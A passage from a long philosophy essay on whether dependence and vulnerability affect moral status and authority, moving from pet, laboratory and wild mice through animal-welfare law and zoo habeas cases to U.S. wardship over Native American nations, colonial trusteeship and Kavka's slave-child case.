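Like Edith, a mouse cannot report what happens to it at night, but unlike her it may have an owner. People can treat three mice very differently even if the mice feel pain, hunger and fear equally. One is a girl's pet, and she takes it to the vet when it stops eating. Another lives in a laboratory, where technicians keep it clean and well fed until a researcher gives it a tumour and then kills it. The third lives behind a kitchen wall, and the family has set traps for it. Delon begins his defence of relational moral status with a contrast like this one.

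Moral individualists such as McMahan would give all three mice the same status. People could still owe them different things, and in one respect they clearly do. The girl has to feed her mouse because she has shut it in a cage where it cannot find food, but she does not have to feed the mouse in the kitchen.

Hurting or killing a mouse is harder to justify by its relation to us. The kitchen mouse fouls the family's food, which may justify killing it if they cannot keep it out. This does not justify a glue board that holds it alive by the feet for two days, because a quick death would protect the food just as well. The laboratory mouse threatens nobody. It depends on the researcher much as the pet mouse depends on the girl, since each gets all its food from the people who caged it. If that dependence gives the girl duties, it can hardly give the researcher permission to cause a tumour. He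 can argue instead that the experiment may save human lives, but if that justifies using the laboratory mouse, it also justifies using the girl's.

### Who has to help

Robert Goodin, whose theory would make Carl responsible for Ben's insulin, starts from duties that almost everyone accepts, such as those to family, friends and clients. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, Goodin (1985) argues that we have these duties because the other person is vulnerable to us, whether or not we have committed ourselves to anything. This differs from a common explanation, that people take on these duties by agreeing to them. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, published the same year and quoted in *The Vulnerability Principle*, he writes that we have special responsibilities to protect others' interests to the extent that they are "specially vulnerable or in some way dependent" on what we choose and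 do.

On this principle, a duty to help depends on who can help as well as who needs help. If a passenger stops breathing on a plane, a nurse on board has a stronger duty to revive him than a philosopher who would not know how. The girl has a special duty to her mouse because she has the cage and the food. If she goes away for a week and leaves her key with the neighbour, the neighbour then has a duty too.

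*Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* points out that agreement cannot explain duties to animals, because one can only make agreements with other moral agents. A defender of agreement could say that the girl accepted the role of owner when she took the mouse home. But suppose the mouse was an unwanted gift from her uncle. She may find it another home, but she has to feed it until then.

In *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), the philosopher Clare Palmer gives a rival explanation, that a duty to help an animal depends on who caused its need. Writing about the book in Rorotoko, she contrasts the wildebeest that drown every year while crossing Kenya's Mara River with a herd of neglected horses in Britain. Nobody says the tourists watching the wildebeest should step in, but there was an outcry about the horses. Palmer thinks both reactions are right. In her view, everyone has a duty not to harm either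 kind of animal, because both can suffer. Unlike the wildebeest, though, horses have been bred by people to depend on them and are kept where they cannot look after themselves.

Hedberg, in *Animals, Relations, and the Laissez-Faire Intuition*, traces Palmer's argument to earlier ones about human beings. Robert Nozick imagined ten people who live alone on separate islands for two years and then discover one another by radio. He thought the one on the poorest island had no claim of justice on the others, who had done nothing to make him poor. Hedberg accepts that we owe more to those whose situation we have caused, but denies that this shows we owe nothing to anyone else. Palmer also draws on Thomas Pogge, who imagined that we found people on Venus who were very badly off. He thought we would breach a duty of beneficence if we could easily help them and did nothing. Hedberg concludes that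 Palmer's best arguments leave room for a weak duty to help wild animals.

### Kittens and rabbits

*Palmer, Ch 6*, a set of teaching notes on Palmer's book, describes a case she uses to test her view. A woman breeds her pedigree cat, but the kittens have defects and she decides not to sell them. When they are a week old, she leaves them in a dumpster. Peter, who has no connection to the woman, walks past.

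The breeder clearly ought to rescue the kittens. Palmer thinks Peter probably ought to as well, although he did not abandon them. Breeders produce kittens because other people buy them, and anyone who has kept a pet has benefited from this practice and helped keep it going. If Peter has never had a pet, Palmer thinks he has a weaker duty, perhaps only to call an animal rescue organisation. He would have this duty because he has gained a little from other people's pets or shares the attitudes that lead people to throw kittens away.

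He can escape even this duty by opposing the practice, for example by supporting a group that campaigns against pet-keeping. This is strange, because the passer-by who has done most for animals would have the least duty to lift the lid. A defender of Palmer can say that such a person would want to help anyway, but that doesn't settle whether walking on would be wrong.

Now suppose Peter finds baby rabbits instead. Their wild mother abandoned them, and no human had anything to do with it. Palmer thinks helping them would be good of Peter but is not his duty. Goodin suggests in passing that his principle covers animals. If it does, Peter has to help either litter, because the rabbits are as helpless as the kittens and he is just as able to save them.

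The two accounts also disagree about the breeder if she has since moved to Australia. Palmer can say she still owes the kittens something and should pay whoever nurses them. Goodin faces the same problem here as in the case of the father who fled abroad.

Goodin seems right about the emergency. If a phone call would save either litter, it is hard to believe that Peter must call for the kittens but may close the lid on the rabbits. A toddler drowning in a puddle has a claim to help from any passer-by, no matter who left him there. Palmer gives the better account of what should happen afterwards. The breeder should pay for the kittens' food and treatment before Peter does, even if Peter is richer.

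On Palmer's account, people also have duties to some wild animals. When developers build houses on land where coyotes hunt and raise their young, the coyotes find it harder to look after themselves. Palmer thinks the new residents, who benefit from the land, should tolerate the coyotes, slow their traffic and leave some of the land wild. But residents should not feed the coyotes, because this would make them more dependent and put them in more danger.

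### Does vulnerability change a mouse's status?

Goodin and Palmer use dependence to decide who has to help an animal. Delon argues in five steps that dependence can also affect the animal's moral status.

1. An animal's moral status consists of the duties that people owe to it directly, at least where these give everyone reasons to act.
2. An animal's vulnerability can depend on its surroundings. A vase is fragile wherever it stands, and so is any exact duplicate of it. But one of two duplicate animals may be in danger while the other is safe.
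3. Vulnerability gives everyone a reason to protect the animal, not only its owner.
4. People owe this protection to the animal itself.
5. So part of its moral status depends on a relational property.

McMahan would reject the conclusion, because he thinks relations create special reasons only for the people in them. Delon, like Kittay, replies that these relations create reasons for outsiders too. He adds that if other people have a reason not to stop a woman from looking after her cat, they owe this to the cat as well as to her.

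We can test the argument from vulnerability with two imaginary, identical mice, Pip and Dot. Pip lives in a barn with plenty of spilled grain and a dripping tap. Dot lives in a glass tank, and her owner has gone away for a week without filling the water bottle. By the second day, anyone who can reach Dot, even a burglar, has a reason to give her water. Nobody has such a reason to help Pip. Delon is therefore right that a mouse's surroundings can give everyone a reason to help it.

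But suppose someone had put Pip in the tank and Dot in the barn. People would then owe Pip what they now owe Dot. It seems that each mouse has had the same claim all along to water from anyone nearby if it would otherwise die of thirst. Their surroundings determine whether anyone has to act on that claim. If a boy pinched both their tails with the same force and caused them the same pain, he would wrong them equally.

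Delon can reply that he defines status as a set of duties that varies with context, and that people owe Dot something today that they do not owe Pip. On this definition, Dot's status falls when somebody fills her bottle, much as installing the insulin machine might change Ben's. Delon may define the word this way, but "Dot has a higher status" then means little more than that Dot needs water. It does not mean that her pain matters more than Pip's, which is usually what people want to know when they compare status. It is better to say that Pip and Dot differ in what protecting them requires.

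Many vulnerabilities of domesticated animals do not depend on their surroundings. Delon mentions the Oncomouse, which scientists at Harvard engineered to develop cancer easily. Any exact duplicate would have the same gene, so this vulnerability is largely intrinsic. Breeders have also produced chickens that grow so fast that some can hardly walk by the time they are slaughtered. A moral individualist can easily object to these animals' suffering, but would need something like Palmer's account to explain why their breeders have a special duty to relieve it.

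### What an owner may do in England

English law treats the girl's mouse as her property, but it also limits what she can do to it. The same rules apply to dogs. If a stranger kicks a pet dog for fun and breaks its leg, he is guilty of causing unnecessary suffering under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, and a court can send him to prison for up to five years. He has probably also committed criminal damage, because the dog belongs to someone else, and the owner can sue him for the vet's bill.

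If the owner breaks the dog's leg, he commits the same welfare offence and faces the same maximum sentence. He does not commit criminal damage, because the dog is his, and nobody can sue him on the dog's behalf. But the Act requires him, unlike the stranger, to take reasonable steps to feed and house the dog properly and to protect it from pain and disease. As with parents and care workers, the law requires more of the person the dependent being relies on.

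Ownership matters most when somebody wants to kill a healthy dog. An owner who is tired of his dog may have it killed, because the Act's ban on unnecessary suffering does not apply to destroying an animal "in an appropriate and humane manner". A vet may refuse, but the owner can look for another. A stranger who killed the dog just as painlessly without the owner's permission would commit criminal damage, which the law treats as an offence against the owner.

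An English dog owner may kill his dog but may not make it suffer unnecessarily. This is almost the reverse of the rule in *State v. Hoover*, under which a North Carolina slaveholder could inflict great pain on a slave but could not kill her. A healthy three-year-old dog that is killed painlessly may still lose ten good years, so the English rule can't be defended on the ground that a painless death does a dog no harm. McMahan would say that a dog has a weaker interest in its future than a person has, but this does not mean it has none.

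A better defence of the rule that lets owners have their dogs killed is that many dogs have nowhere to go, and that some owners would otherwise abandon theirs. This might justify killing some unwanted dogs, but not one that a neighbour has offered to take. German law is stricter and requires a reasonable ground for killing any vertebrate.

The pet mouse has the same protection under the 2006 Act as a dog. The Act does not apply to what a researcher lawfully does to the laboratory mouse under a separate licensing law. It also generally does not protect the kitchen mouse while it lives wild, although setting a glue trap for a mouse without a licence has been a crime in England since 2024. The law treats the three mice differently because of their relations to people, although their capacities are the same.

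### Chimpanzees and elephants in court

These English laws do not let anyone go to court in an animal's name to challenge its owner's right to keep it. In the United States, the Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, has tried to do this through habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. Its cases concern chimpanzees and elephants, which are not domesticated but in a zoo depend on their keepers as completely as pets do.

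In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (Ackerman, 2025), the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a petition concerning seven chimpanzees at a family-owned zoo. The lawyer John Simpson (2025) sets out the court's reasons in *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another "Personhood" Case*. For centuries the common law had treated animals as property and recognised only human beings and artificial bodies, such as companies, as persons. The judges refused to make an exception for intelligent animals because they saw no natural place to stop. They also rejected a comparison with slaves, reasoning that slavery was an atrocity because it treated persons as property. They said that a central part of being a person is the ability to give up some natural liberty and obey the community's laws, which chimpanzees cannot do.

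Neither Edith nor a newborn can obey laws either, but a court would surely consider a habeas petition for one of them. The judges could answer that both are human, but then the ability to obey laws would not be the deciding factor. Their account of slavery is convincing, but it does not answer the chimpanzees' lawyers, who were disputing whether only human beings can be persons.

The courts' better argument is that judges should not make so large a change. The Colorado Supreme Court relied partly on this in January 2025, when it rejected a petition for five elephants. Merrill reports in *Elephants denied ‘personhood’ must sue to leave Colorado zoo* that the judges thought the legislature would have said so explicitly if it had wanted such a "monumental change".

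On 17 July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), leaving the appeal court's decision in place. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented. Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* (2026) reports that she thought the case raised new questions worth considering. In August the Nonhuman Rights Project filed a *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026).

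New York's highest court had rejected a similar petition in 2022 for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The Swaddle's *A Zoo Elephant Named ‘Happy’ Is Not a Legal Person* quotes two of the court's arguments. The first was that recognising Happy as a person would call pet ownership into question. This may be true, but it is no objection for someone who thinks pet ownership should be questioned. The second was that the campaigners had implicitly admitted that Happy had no right to liberty, because they wanted to move her to a sanctuary rather than free her from confinement altogether. This does not follow, because a being that needs a keeper may still have a claim against a particular one. When a court moves a child from a violent uncle to foster parents, nobody concludes that she had no right to leave the uncle.

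In *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a former judge of Pakistan's Supreme Court and a Harvard law professor say that under habeas corpus, a confiner must answer one question: "By what right do you hold this being?" They want Hawaiʻi's courts to put that question to the Honolulu Zoo, which keeps two elephants, Mari and Vaigai.

The elephants' captors seized them from wild herds when they were young. The zoo might answer that the elephants were gifts from India, but a gift, like a sale, passes on only the rights the giver had. The zoo could more plausibly say that the two elephants, aged about fifty-one and forty, can no longer look after themselves after decades in captivity. That would justify somebody in keeping them, but this authority would rest on a duty of care, so the zoo would have to show that its enclosure is good enough for them. An expert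 for the campaigners put their usable space at about 1.1 acres, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*.

The lower courts never required the zoo to respond, because they held that only humans can use habeas corpus. Hawaiʻi's Supreme Court heard the appeal on 9 November 2026 and has not yet ruled. At the hearing, Justice Sabrina McKenna worried that petitions for other animals could flood the courts. The campaigners' lawyer argued that elephants qualify because they are autonomous, citing their self-awareness, empathy and long memories. Even if he wins, the decision may do little for a hen or a mouse. It might also do little for some domesticated animals, because breeders have made them less able to manage on their own.

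### Whether to stop breeding them

Gary Francione, an American law professor, argues that better welfare laws cannot do much for animals while people own them. He says courts deciding whether suffering is necessary usually accept the owner's purpose and ask only whether the suffering serves it. English farmers, for example, may castrate piglets less than a week old without an anaesthetic. Ruffin reasoned similarly when he gave slaveholders whatever power their profit required.

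Francione holds that every animal that can feel has a right not to be property. He thinks people should look after the domesticated animals that already exist but breed no more, not even as much-loved pets. A dog depends on its owner to decide when it eats, when it goes outside and whether it meets other dogs. Unlike a child, it never outgrows this dependence. Francione writes that domesticated animals live in a "netherworld of vulnerability", because they belong fully to neither the human world nor the wild.

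Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka agree that nobody should own animals or kill them for food. But in *Zoopolis* (2011) they argue that domesticated animals should become citizens of the societies they live in. Because human beings brought these animals into their communities by force, they think people have a duty to include them rather than let them die out. They compare the animals to Africans whom slave traders took to America, and say that justice required equal citizenship for those Africans' descendants, not their disappearance.

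Donaldson and Kymlicka think dogs can take part in decisions, though not by voting. Their model is disabled people who make decisions with support, as Jenny Hatch did. A dog has preferences, and someone who knows it well can often tell which walk it likes or which visitor frightens it. Donaldson and Kymlicka also deny that dependence is undignified in itself. A dog pawing at its empty bowl wants its dinner, and looks servile only to someone who despises need. Donaldson and Kymlicka would treat a mouse living in the kitchen differently, as a resident that may live among us but has fewer claims on our help.

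They seem right about dignity, since otherwise Edith's life would be undignified too. But Francione can make an argument from domination, which is harder to answer. A dog cannot dismiss its owner or complain about him, and hardly anyone inspects private homes. Making the dog a citizen would help only if someone other than the owner could speak for it and had the power to intervene. England already struggles to check on disabled people whose carers may be depriving them of liberty, and the United Kingdom has more than ten million pet dogs, so Francione has good reason to doubt that the authorities would protect dogs well.

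His own proposal would also involve a great deal of control, because people would have to sterilise nearly every domesticated animal or keep males and females apart. Francione could rightly answer that vets already sterilise millions of pets, and that nobody wrongs a dog by never bringing it into existence. But the animals alive now would still lose the chance to mate and raise young, and not always for their own good.

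The case for ending breeding is strongest for animals whose inherited traits make them suffer, such as flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, and weaker for healthy mongrels in good homes. Donaldson and Kymlicka could accept that people should stop breeding dogs with such traits and should breed only as many healthy dogs as they can properly look after.

### Contempt for the dependent

Sunaura Taylor, an American artist and writer who uses a wheelchair, argues in *Beasts of Burden* (2017) that people show dependent animals the same contempt they show disabled people. In 1980 the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott wrote that people had bred farm animals for "docility, tractability, stupidity, and dependency", and thought it made no sense to talk of liberating them. Others defend eating farm animals by saying that the animals could not survive without farmers. Taylor thinks people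 who say such things measure a life's worth by its independence. Disabled people have often heard, for the same reason, that their lives are worth less or that they are a burden.

Taylor opposes using animals for food, so she shares many of Francione's aims. But she is troubled by the suggestion that certain animals should stop existing because they will always depend on others. People have said much the same about disabled people, sometimes in support of sterilising them. Kittay objects to comparing her daughter with animals, but Taylor thinks that such a comparison degrades a disabled person only if we already look down on animals.

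The best reply on Francione's behalf is that he objects to creating dependents for our own use, not to the dependents themselves. It would be wrong to breed deaf puppies so that they stayed close to their owners, and someone can say so without thinking less of deaf dogs. Disabled people, unlike domesticated animals, are not bred to provide company or wool. Francione would also object to breeding slaves who could look after themselves, so his main argument does not rely on contempt for dependence. He and his partner have taken in rescued dogs, and he thinks everyone who can should do the same.

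The reply does not address Francione's further complaint that dogs live among dangers they do not understand, such as traffic. Edith does not understand traffic either, and the usual response is for someone to go out with her. If Francione relied only on ownership and domination, Taylor would have much less to object to. Callicott's remark is harder to defend, because it treats the animals' dependence as a reason to care less about them. Farmers bred sheep whose fleeces keep growing until someone shears them, and a ewe's inability to shear herself does not reduce her suffering when she is left unshorn in a hot summer.

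## Native American nations as wards of the United States

Unlike animals bred to depend on people, Native American nations had fed and governed themselves for centuries. By the 1880s many of them needed federal rations, and in 1886 the U.S. Supreme Court treated this need as a reason for Congress to govern the nations.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Kagama* arose from a killing on the Hoopa Valley Reservation in northern California. Prosecutors accused Kagama, an Indian (the term American law still uses), of murdering Iyouse, another Indian. They charged him under the Major Crimes Act of 1885, which let federal courts try Indians for murder and six other crimes on reservations within a state, even when the victim was also an Indian.

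Before the Major Crimes Act, tribes mostly dealt with serious crimes between their own members themselves. In 1881 a Sioux man called Crow Dog shot a chief, and the two families settled the matter with $600, eight horses and a blanket. A federal court sentenced Crow Dog to hang anyway, but the Supreme Court freed him because no statute gave federal judges power over the case. Congress passed the Act in response.

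Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, and these do not include a general power to punish murder. The government's lawyers relied on the clause that lets Congress regulate commerce with the Indian tribes. Justice Samuel Miller, writing for a unanimous Court, called this "a very strained construction" because the Act had nothing to do with trade, but he upheld the Act on another ground.

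### From protection to power

Miller's main argument has five steps.

1. The tribes are weak, and depend on the United States for their political rights and largely for their daily food.
2. The states give them no protection, and the people of those states are often their "deadliest enemies".
3. The tribes' weakness is largely due to the way the federal government has dealt with them, and it has promised in treaties to protect them.
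4. So the federal government has a duty to protect them.
5. With this duty comes the power to govern them, including the power to try one Indian for killing another.

Miller did not ask whether the people of Hoopa Valley lived on federal rations. Even if they did, needing food from others does not make people unable to run their own affairs. Ben cannot make insulin, but he can still settle a quarrel with his sister. The Sioux families depended on rations when they settled Crow Dog's case for $600 and eight horses. People can disagree about whether that was enough punishment for killing a man without either side being incapable of justice.

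The step from a duty to protect people to a power over them needs the most support. A duty to protect someone does require some means of doing it, as Locke argued about parents, but the means have to suit the danger. The danger Miller described came from white neighbours. Congress had been punishing settlers who attacked friendly Indians on Indian land since 1790, and it did not need power over the Indians to do so. A people that asks for protection from outsiders does not thereby give the protector authority over its own members.

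Miller could have answered that Iyouse also needed protection, from Kagama. This is a better argument, because a duty to protect a people is presumably also a duty to protect the individuals in it. It would justify federal intervention where a tribe left victims with no redress. But Miller gave no evidence that this had happened at Hoopa Valley, and the Act covered reservations in every state, regardless of how the tribes there dealt with crime.

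Miller also argued that power over the tribes must belong to the federal government because it had never existed anywhere else, and because only that government could enforce its laws on all the tribes. In the first claim, he overlooked the tribes' power over themselves, although he had just acknowledged that they regulated their own "internal and social relations". The second claim appeals to force, and the same reasoning would give Rousseau's robber a right to the purse.

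### A dependence the government had caused

Miller admitted that the federal government had largely caused the tribes' weakness, and counted this as a reason it owed them protection. That seems right, but he then let the government gain authority from the harm it had done. If a driver cripples a pedestrian, a court may order him to pay for her care for the rest of her life. The court would not make him her guardian, and she probably would not need one.

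Parents also have authority over someone they made dependent. But that authority rests on the child's inability to decide for himself, and they did not take away an independent life he had before.

If causing dependence gave a government power, any government that wanted to rule a people would have a reason to make them dependent. Something close to this happened to the Sioux in 1876, ten years before *Kagama*. They could no longer live by hunting, and Congress refused to pay for more rations until they gave up the Black Hills, where prospectors had found gold. Their treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to sign any sale of land, but Congress took the hills after about a tenth had signed.

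The tribes also had no way to end the wardship. A child's guardianship ends when she grows up, and an adult under guardianship can ask a court to restore her rights, but Miller named no test that a tribe could pass. Individuals could not easily leave either. John Elk left his tribe, moved to Omaha and tried to register to vote, but in 1884 the Supreme Court ruled that he was not a citizen. That ruling contributed to the dependence Miller described two years later, when he wrote that Indians depended on the United States for their political rights.

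Lobsenz writes in *Dependent Indian Communities* that officials originally meant the dependence to be temporary. They expected Indians to take up farming, become "civilised" and merge with the white population, so a tribe's dependence would end when the tribe ceased to exist. The plan also served the officials' interest in acquiring land. In 1803 Thomas Jefferson told Andrew Jackson that teaching Indians to farm was the main way to get their land.

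Congress put a version of the plan into practice in the 1950s, when it began to end its relationship with more than a hundred tribes and bands. The Menominee of Wisconsin lost their reservation's legal status, and their hospital closed. They campaigned to become a federally recognised tribe again, and in 1973 Congress, which had ended the wardship, agreed to resume it.

### Wards and protected nations

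The comparison with wards came from Chief Justice John Marshall, half a century before *Kagama*. In 1828 and 1829 Georgia passed laws to divide up the Cherokees' territory and abolish their government, and the Cherokees asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop the state. Their petition, which appears in the report of *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), described their constitution, courts and schools, and complained that Georgia now treated it as murder when a Cherokee official carried out a death sentence. They had already asked the President for help, but he replied that he had no power to protect them from Georgia's laws.

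Marshall accepted that the Cherokees were a state but held that they were not a "foreign state", so they could not bring the case. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and said that their relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". If a guardian lets a thief take a child's property, another adult can ask a court to step in. But the Cherokees could not sue, even though the United States would not act to protect them.

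A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case that Samuel Worcester, a missionary and Cherokee ally, was able to bring. Georgia had sentenced him to four years' hard labour for living in Cherokee country without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force there.

Marshall had to explain what the Cherokees gave up when they accepted American protection in a treaty of 1785. In his view, they had gained a promise that the United States would punish attacks on them, and had kept their own government. "Protection does not imply the destruction of the protected," he wrote. One article did give Congress the right of "managing all their affairs". He read this as referring to trade, the article's main subject, because he could not believe that a nation would surrender its self-government through a phrase in an article about something else.

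He added that weak European states had often accepted a stronger state's protection while still governing themselves. Similarly, the United States agreed in 1951 to defend Iceland, which has no army, but that agreement does not let Congress write Iceland's criminal law.

Marshall's reasoning about protection applies whoever does the protecting, although a defender of *Kagama* can point out that his ruling limited Georgia's power, not that of Congress. Marshall had said only that the tribes' position *resembled* a ward's, but Miller wrote that they "are the wards of the nation". He cited *Worcester* in support, even though Marshall had explained there why a protected people may govern itself.

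Marshall's ruling did not save the Cherokees. Georgia kept Worcester in prison for most of another year. In 1838 federal troops began to force the Cherokees west, and several thousand of them died.

### Breaking a treaty

In 1867 Kiowa and Comanche leaders signed a treaty that gave their peoples a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. As with the Sioux, nobody could buy more of their land unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a deal that would give each tribal member a plot and open the rest to settlers. The tribes said that interpreters had misled the men who signed, and too few appeared to have signed, according to the Interior Department's own figures. Congress approved an altered version in 1900 without asking the tribes to agree to the changes.

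Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued the Secretary of the Interior, but in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court held that it did not matter whether the commissioners had cheated or whether enough men had signed the agreement. Justice Edward White quoted *Kagama* at length and concluded that Congress had plenary, or full, authority over the tribes' affairs and could break a treaty with them. He worried that if Congress needed the tribes' consent, it might be unable to sell their land in an emergency. He also said that judges must presume Congress had acted in good faith.

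Miller had derived the government's power partly from its treaty promises, and White now let Congress use that power to break one. White described the sale as a change in how the government had invested the tribes' property. A private guardian who sold a child's land against a written promise would have to justify the sale to a judge, but Lone Wolf had no judge who would make Congress do the same. Settlers had been living on the land since 1901.

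### What a guardian would owe

Defenders of wardship argue that it also binds the guardian. A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit, and courts can make him pay if he misuses it. American judges have applied this idea to the federal government more strictly since *Lone Wolf*. In 1935 they made the government compensate the Creek Nation for land the government had wrongly sold, and said that its power had limits "inhering in such a guardianship". In 1980 they refused to simply presume that Congress had acted in good faith when it took the Black Hills, and upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux, who have never accepted the money because they want the land.

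Tribes also have reason to want the relationship to continue. It supports federal spending on their hospitals and schools, and the Menominee were worse off after the government ended theirs. Someone can think the United States owes the tribes this help without thinking it has the right to rule them.

Courts have been less willing to make the government provide what tribes need. The New Republic's *Clarence Thomas Wants to Demolish Indian Law* describes a case the Navajo Nation lost in 2023. About a third of the people on its reservation have no running water, and the Nation wanted the government to enforce its water rights. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Navajos' 1868 treaty did not require the government to take active steps to secure water for them. If Congress's power over the tribes comes from a duty to meet their needs, it is hard to see why the duty should be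 so much smaller than the power.

In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), the legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent set out what authority of this kind would require. They argue that every state holds its power in trust for the people subject to it. They do not think each person has to consent, because people need a shared legal order to be secure from one another. But a state exceeds its authority if it uses people merely as a means to someone else's ends or exposes them to domination.

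By this standard, Congress could not sell the Kiowas' land to suit settlers. It would owe them reasons for its actions and access to a court that could overrule it. Fox-Decent has applied the theory to Canada, where courts hold that the Crown has fiduciary duties to indigenous peoples. In *Guerin v. The Queen* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a $10 million award against the Crown because officials had leased the Musqueam band's land to a golf club on worse terms than the band had agreed to.

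The theory is better at explaining how a government should use its authority than which government should have it. If authority rests on people's need for a legal order, the Cherokees of 1831 had already met that need with their own constitution and courts. Even an honest and careful trustee should not manage the estate of someone who already manages it well. Criddle and Fox-Decent could answer that replacing a people's own institutions is a form of domination. This would be a good answer, but it would also undermine most of *Kagama*.

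### *Brackeen* and *Veneno*

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) concerned a protective use of the federal power. By the 1970s, state and private agencies were removing an alarming number of Indian children from their families, often without good reason. The Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 made such removals harder, gave tribal courts sole authority over custody cases about children living on reservations, and required state courts to prefer Indian homes for other Indian children. In *Haaland*, Texas and several families argued that Congress had no power to pass the Act.

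The Court rejected the challenge by seven votes to two. Justice Amy Coney Barrett traced Congress's power to several sources, including the commerce clause and the power to make treaties, and said that the trust relationship "informs" how Congress uses it. She wrote that the power must come from "the Constitution, not the atmosphere". But her opinion did not overrule *Kagama*, and she acknowledged that the Court had repeatedly said the power had limits "without saying what they are".

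The Act protects the tribes by strengthening their own institutions, so it avoids the main objection to *Kagama*. It does not remove every worry about control, because a nation free from outside rule still has to justify its authority over its own members. One of the children was a small boy who had lived with his foster parents for more than a year. His parents and grandmother wanted the couple to adopt him, but the Navajo and Cherokee Nations opposed the adoption.

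Two justices criticized *Kagama*. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result. In a part of his opinion that no other justice joined, he argued that the commerce clause lets Congress regulate other people's dealings with the tribes but not take over the tribes' self-government. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, found no evidence that the founders thought of the government as a general guardian of the tribes, since it was sometimes at war with them. He also asked why the government would have signed treaties promising to protect particular tribes if it was already their guardian.

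Gorsuch and Thomas returned to the subject on 10 November 2025, when the Court refused to hear an appeal by Quentin Veneno, who had asked it to overrule *Kagama* (SCOTUSblog, *Veneno v. United States*, 2025). In a dissent that Thomas joined, Gorsuch called plenary power a theory that "should make this Court blush" (*Veneno v. United States*, 2025). He argued that tribes could try serious crimes themselves, and that those who wanted federal help could agree to it by treaty. Federal involvement would then rest on the tribes' consent rather than on an inference from their weakness, though tribes have reason to be wary of treaties after what happened to Lone Wolf.

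Another objection is practical. A separate federal law generally limits tribal courts to sentences of three years in prison per offence, so a tribe that took over murder trials now could not punish a murderer adequately. Gorsuch could reply that if Congress has no power over the tribes' internal affairs, this limit is invalid too. Small tribes would still need time and money to build prisons and train judges.

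Ending the federal power might not leave the tribes free either. Turtle Talk's *Veneno v. United States*, a post on an Indian law blog, notes that Thomas and Gorsuch seem to want very different outcomes. Gorsuch thinks the states have almost no authority over tribes, whereas Thomas would allow them more. If Thomas's view prevailed, the tribes could come under state control instead of federal control, and Miller's remark about their deadliest enemies would matter again.

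*Kagama* still stands. *Justices Uphold 10th Circ. Native American Assault Rulings* (Owens, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Court left in place two rulings that the Major Crimes Act does not cover simple assault. Those cases concerned what the Act means, not whether it is valid. According to SCOTUSblog's *Conservative justices question the foundation of U.S. colonial rule*, the plenary power doctrine would even allow Congress to dissolve a tribe for no reason.

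### Unready for independence

European governments defended colonial rule with an argument much like Miller's. After the First World War, the League of Nations put former German and Ottoman territories under the victors' control. Its covenant described the people there as not yet able to stand by themselves, and called their welfare a sacred trust.

The United Nations General Assembly rejected this reasoning on 14 December 1960. Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, says that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never be a "pretext for delaying independence". Eighty-nine countries voted for it and none against, but nine abstained, including Britain, France and the United States.

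Belgium had controlled education in the Congo for half a century, but when it left in June 1960 the country had fewer than thirty university graduates. The army mutinied within a week. A Belgian official could object that this proved the Congolese had not been ready for independence. But a government that may stay until its subjects are ready, and also decides who goes to university, can stay as long as it likes. The lack of graduates gave the Congolese a strong claim to teachers and money from Belgium, but it did not entitle Belgium to rule them for another fifty years.

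A seven-year-old has to wait to make their own decisions, but a people should not have to, because a nation, however poor, contains adults. They may govern badly, as adults in rich countries also do, but they can judge their own interests and replace their leaders.

The declaration did not free the tribes. A resolution passed the next day focused on territories geographically separate from the country that ruled them, which left out nations inside the United States. Most tribes today want self-government rather than full independence. Miller had also relied on geography, arguing that the tribes lived within the limits of the United States, but the people of Hoopa Valley had lived there since long before the country existed.

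## Persons created to serve their makers

Unlike the people of Hoopa Valley, a person created as a servant cannot complain that his master took away an independent life, because he would never have existed if the master had not wanted a servant.

In 1982, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a couple who sign a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man, who will pay them $50,000 and keep the child as a slave. Kazez (2010), in *The Ethics of Procreation*, adds that the couple want the money for a yacht and that the master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The boy would be much better off free, but he finds his life worth living and does not wish he had never been born.

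### The slave child

It is surprisingly hard to say that the couple harmed Tom by conceiving him, because harming him would mean making him worse off than he would otherwise have been. If they had turned down the contract, they would have had no child, or would have conceived a different child at another time, from a different egg and sperm. Tom would not have existed in either case, so his only alternative to being born a slave was never to exist.

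If an act can be wrong only when it is bad for someone, the couple seem to have done nothing wrong by conceiving him. Most philosophers find conclusions of this kind unbelievable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* lists a few who accept them, including David Boonin, who also defended Thomson on abortion.

The puzzle applies only to conceiving Tom, not to what people did to him afterwards. When the couple hand him over, he already exists and could grow up as their free son, so handing him over makes him much worse off. The master harms Tom in the same ordinary way every day he keeps him. He cannot defend himself by saying that Tom would not exist without the contract, because Tom would still exist if the master freed him.

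On one view, the couple also acted wrongly in conceiving Tom, because they wronged him without harming him. James Woodward, drawing on an earlier example, imagines an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The agent accidentally saved Smith's life but still violated his right to fair treatment. Tom's parents likewise set out to violate his right not to be a slave, and did, even though the same plan gave him a life he values.

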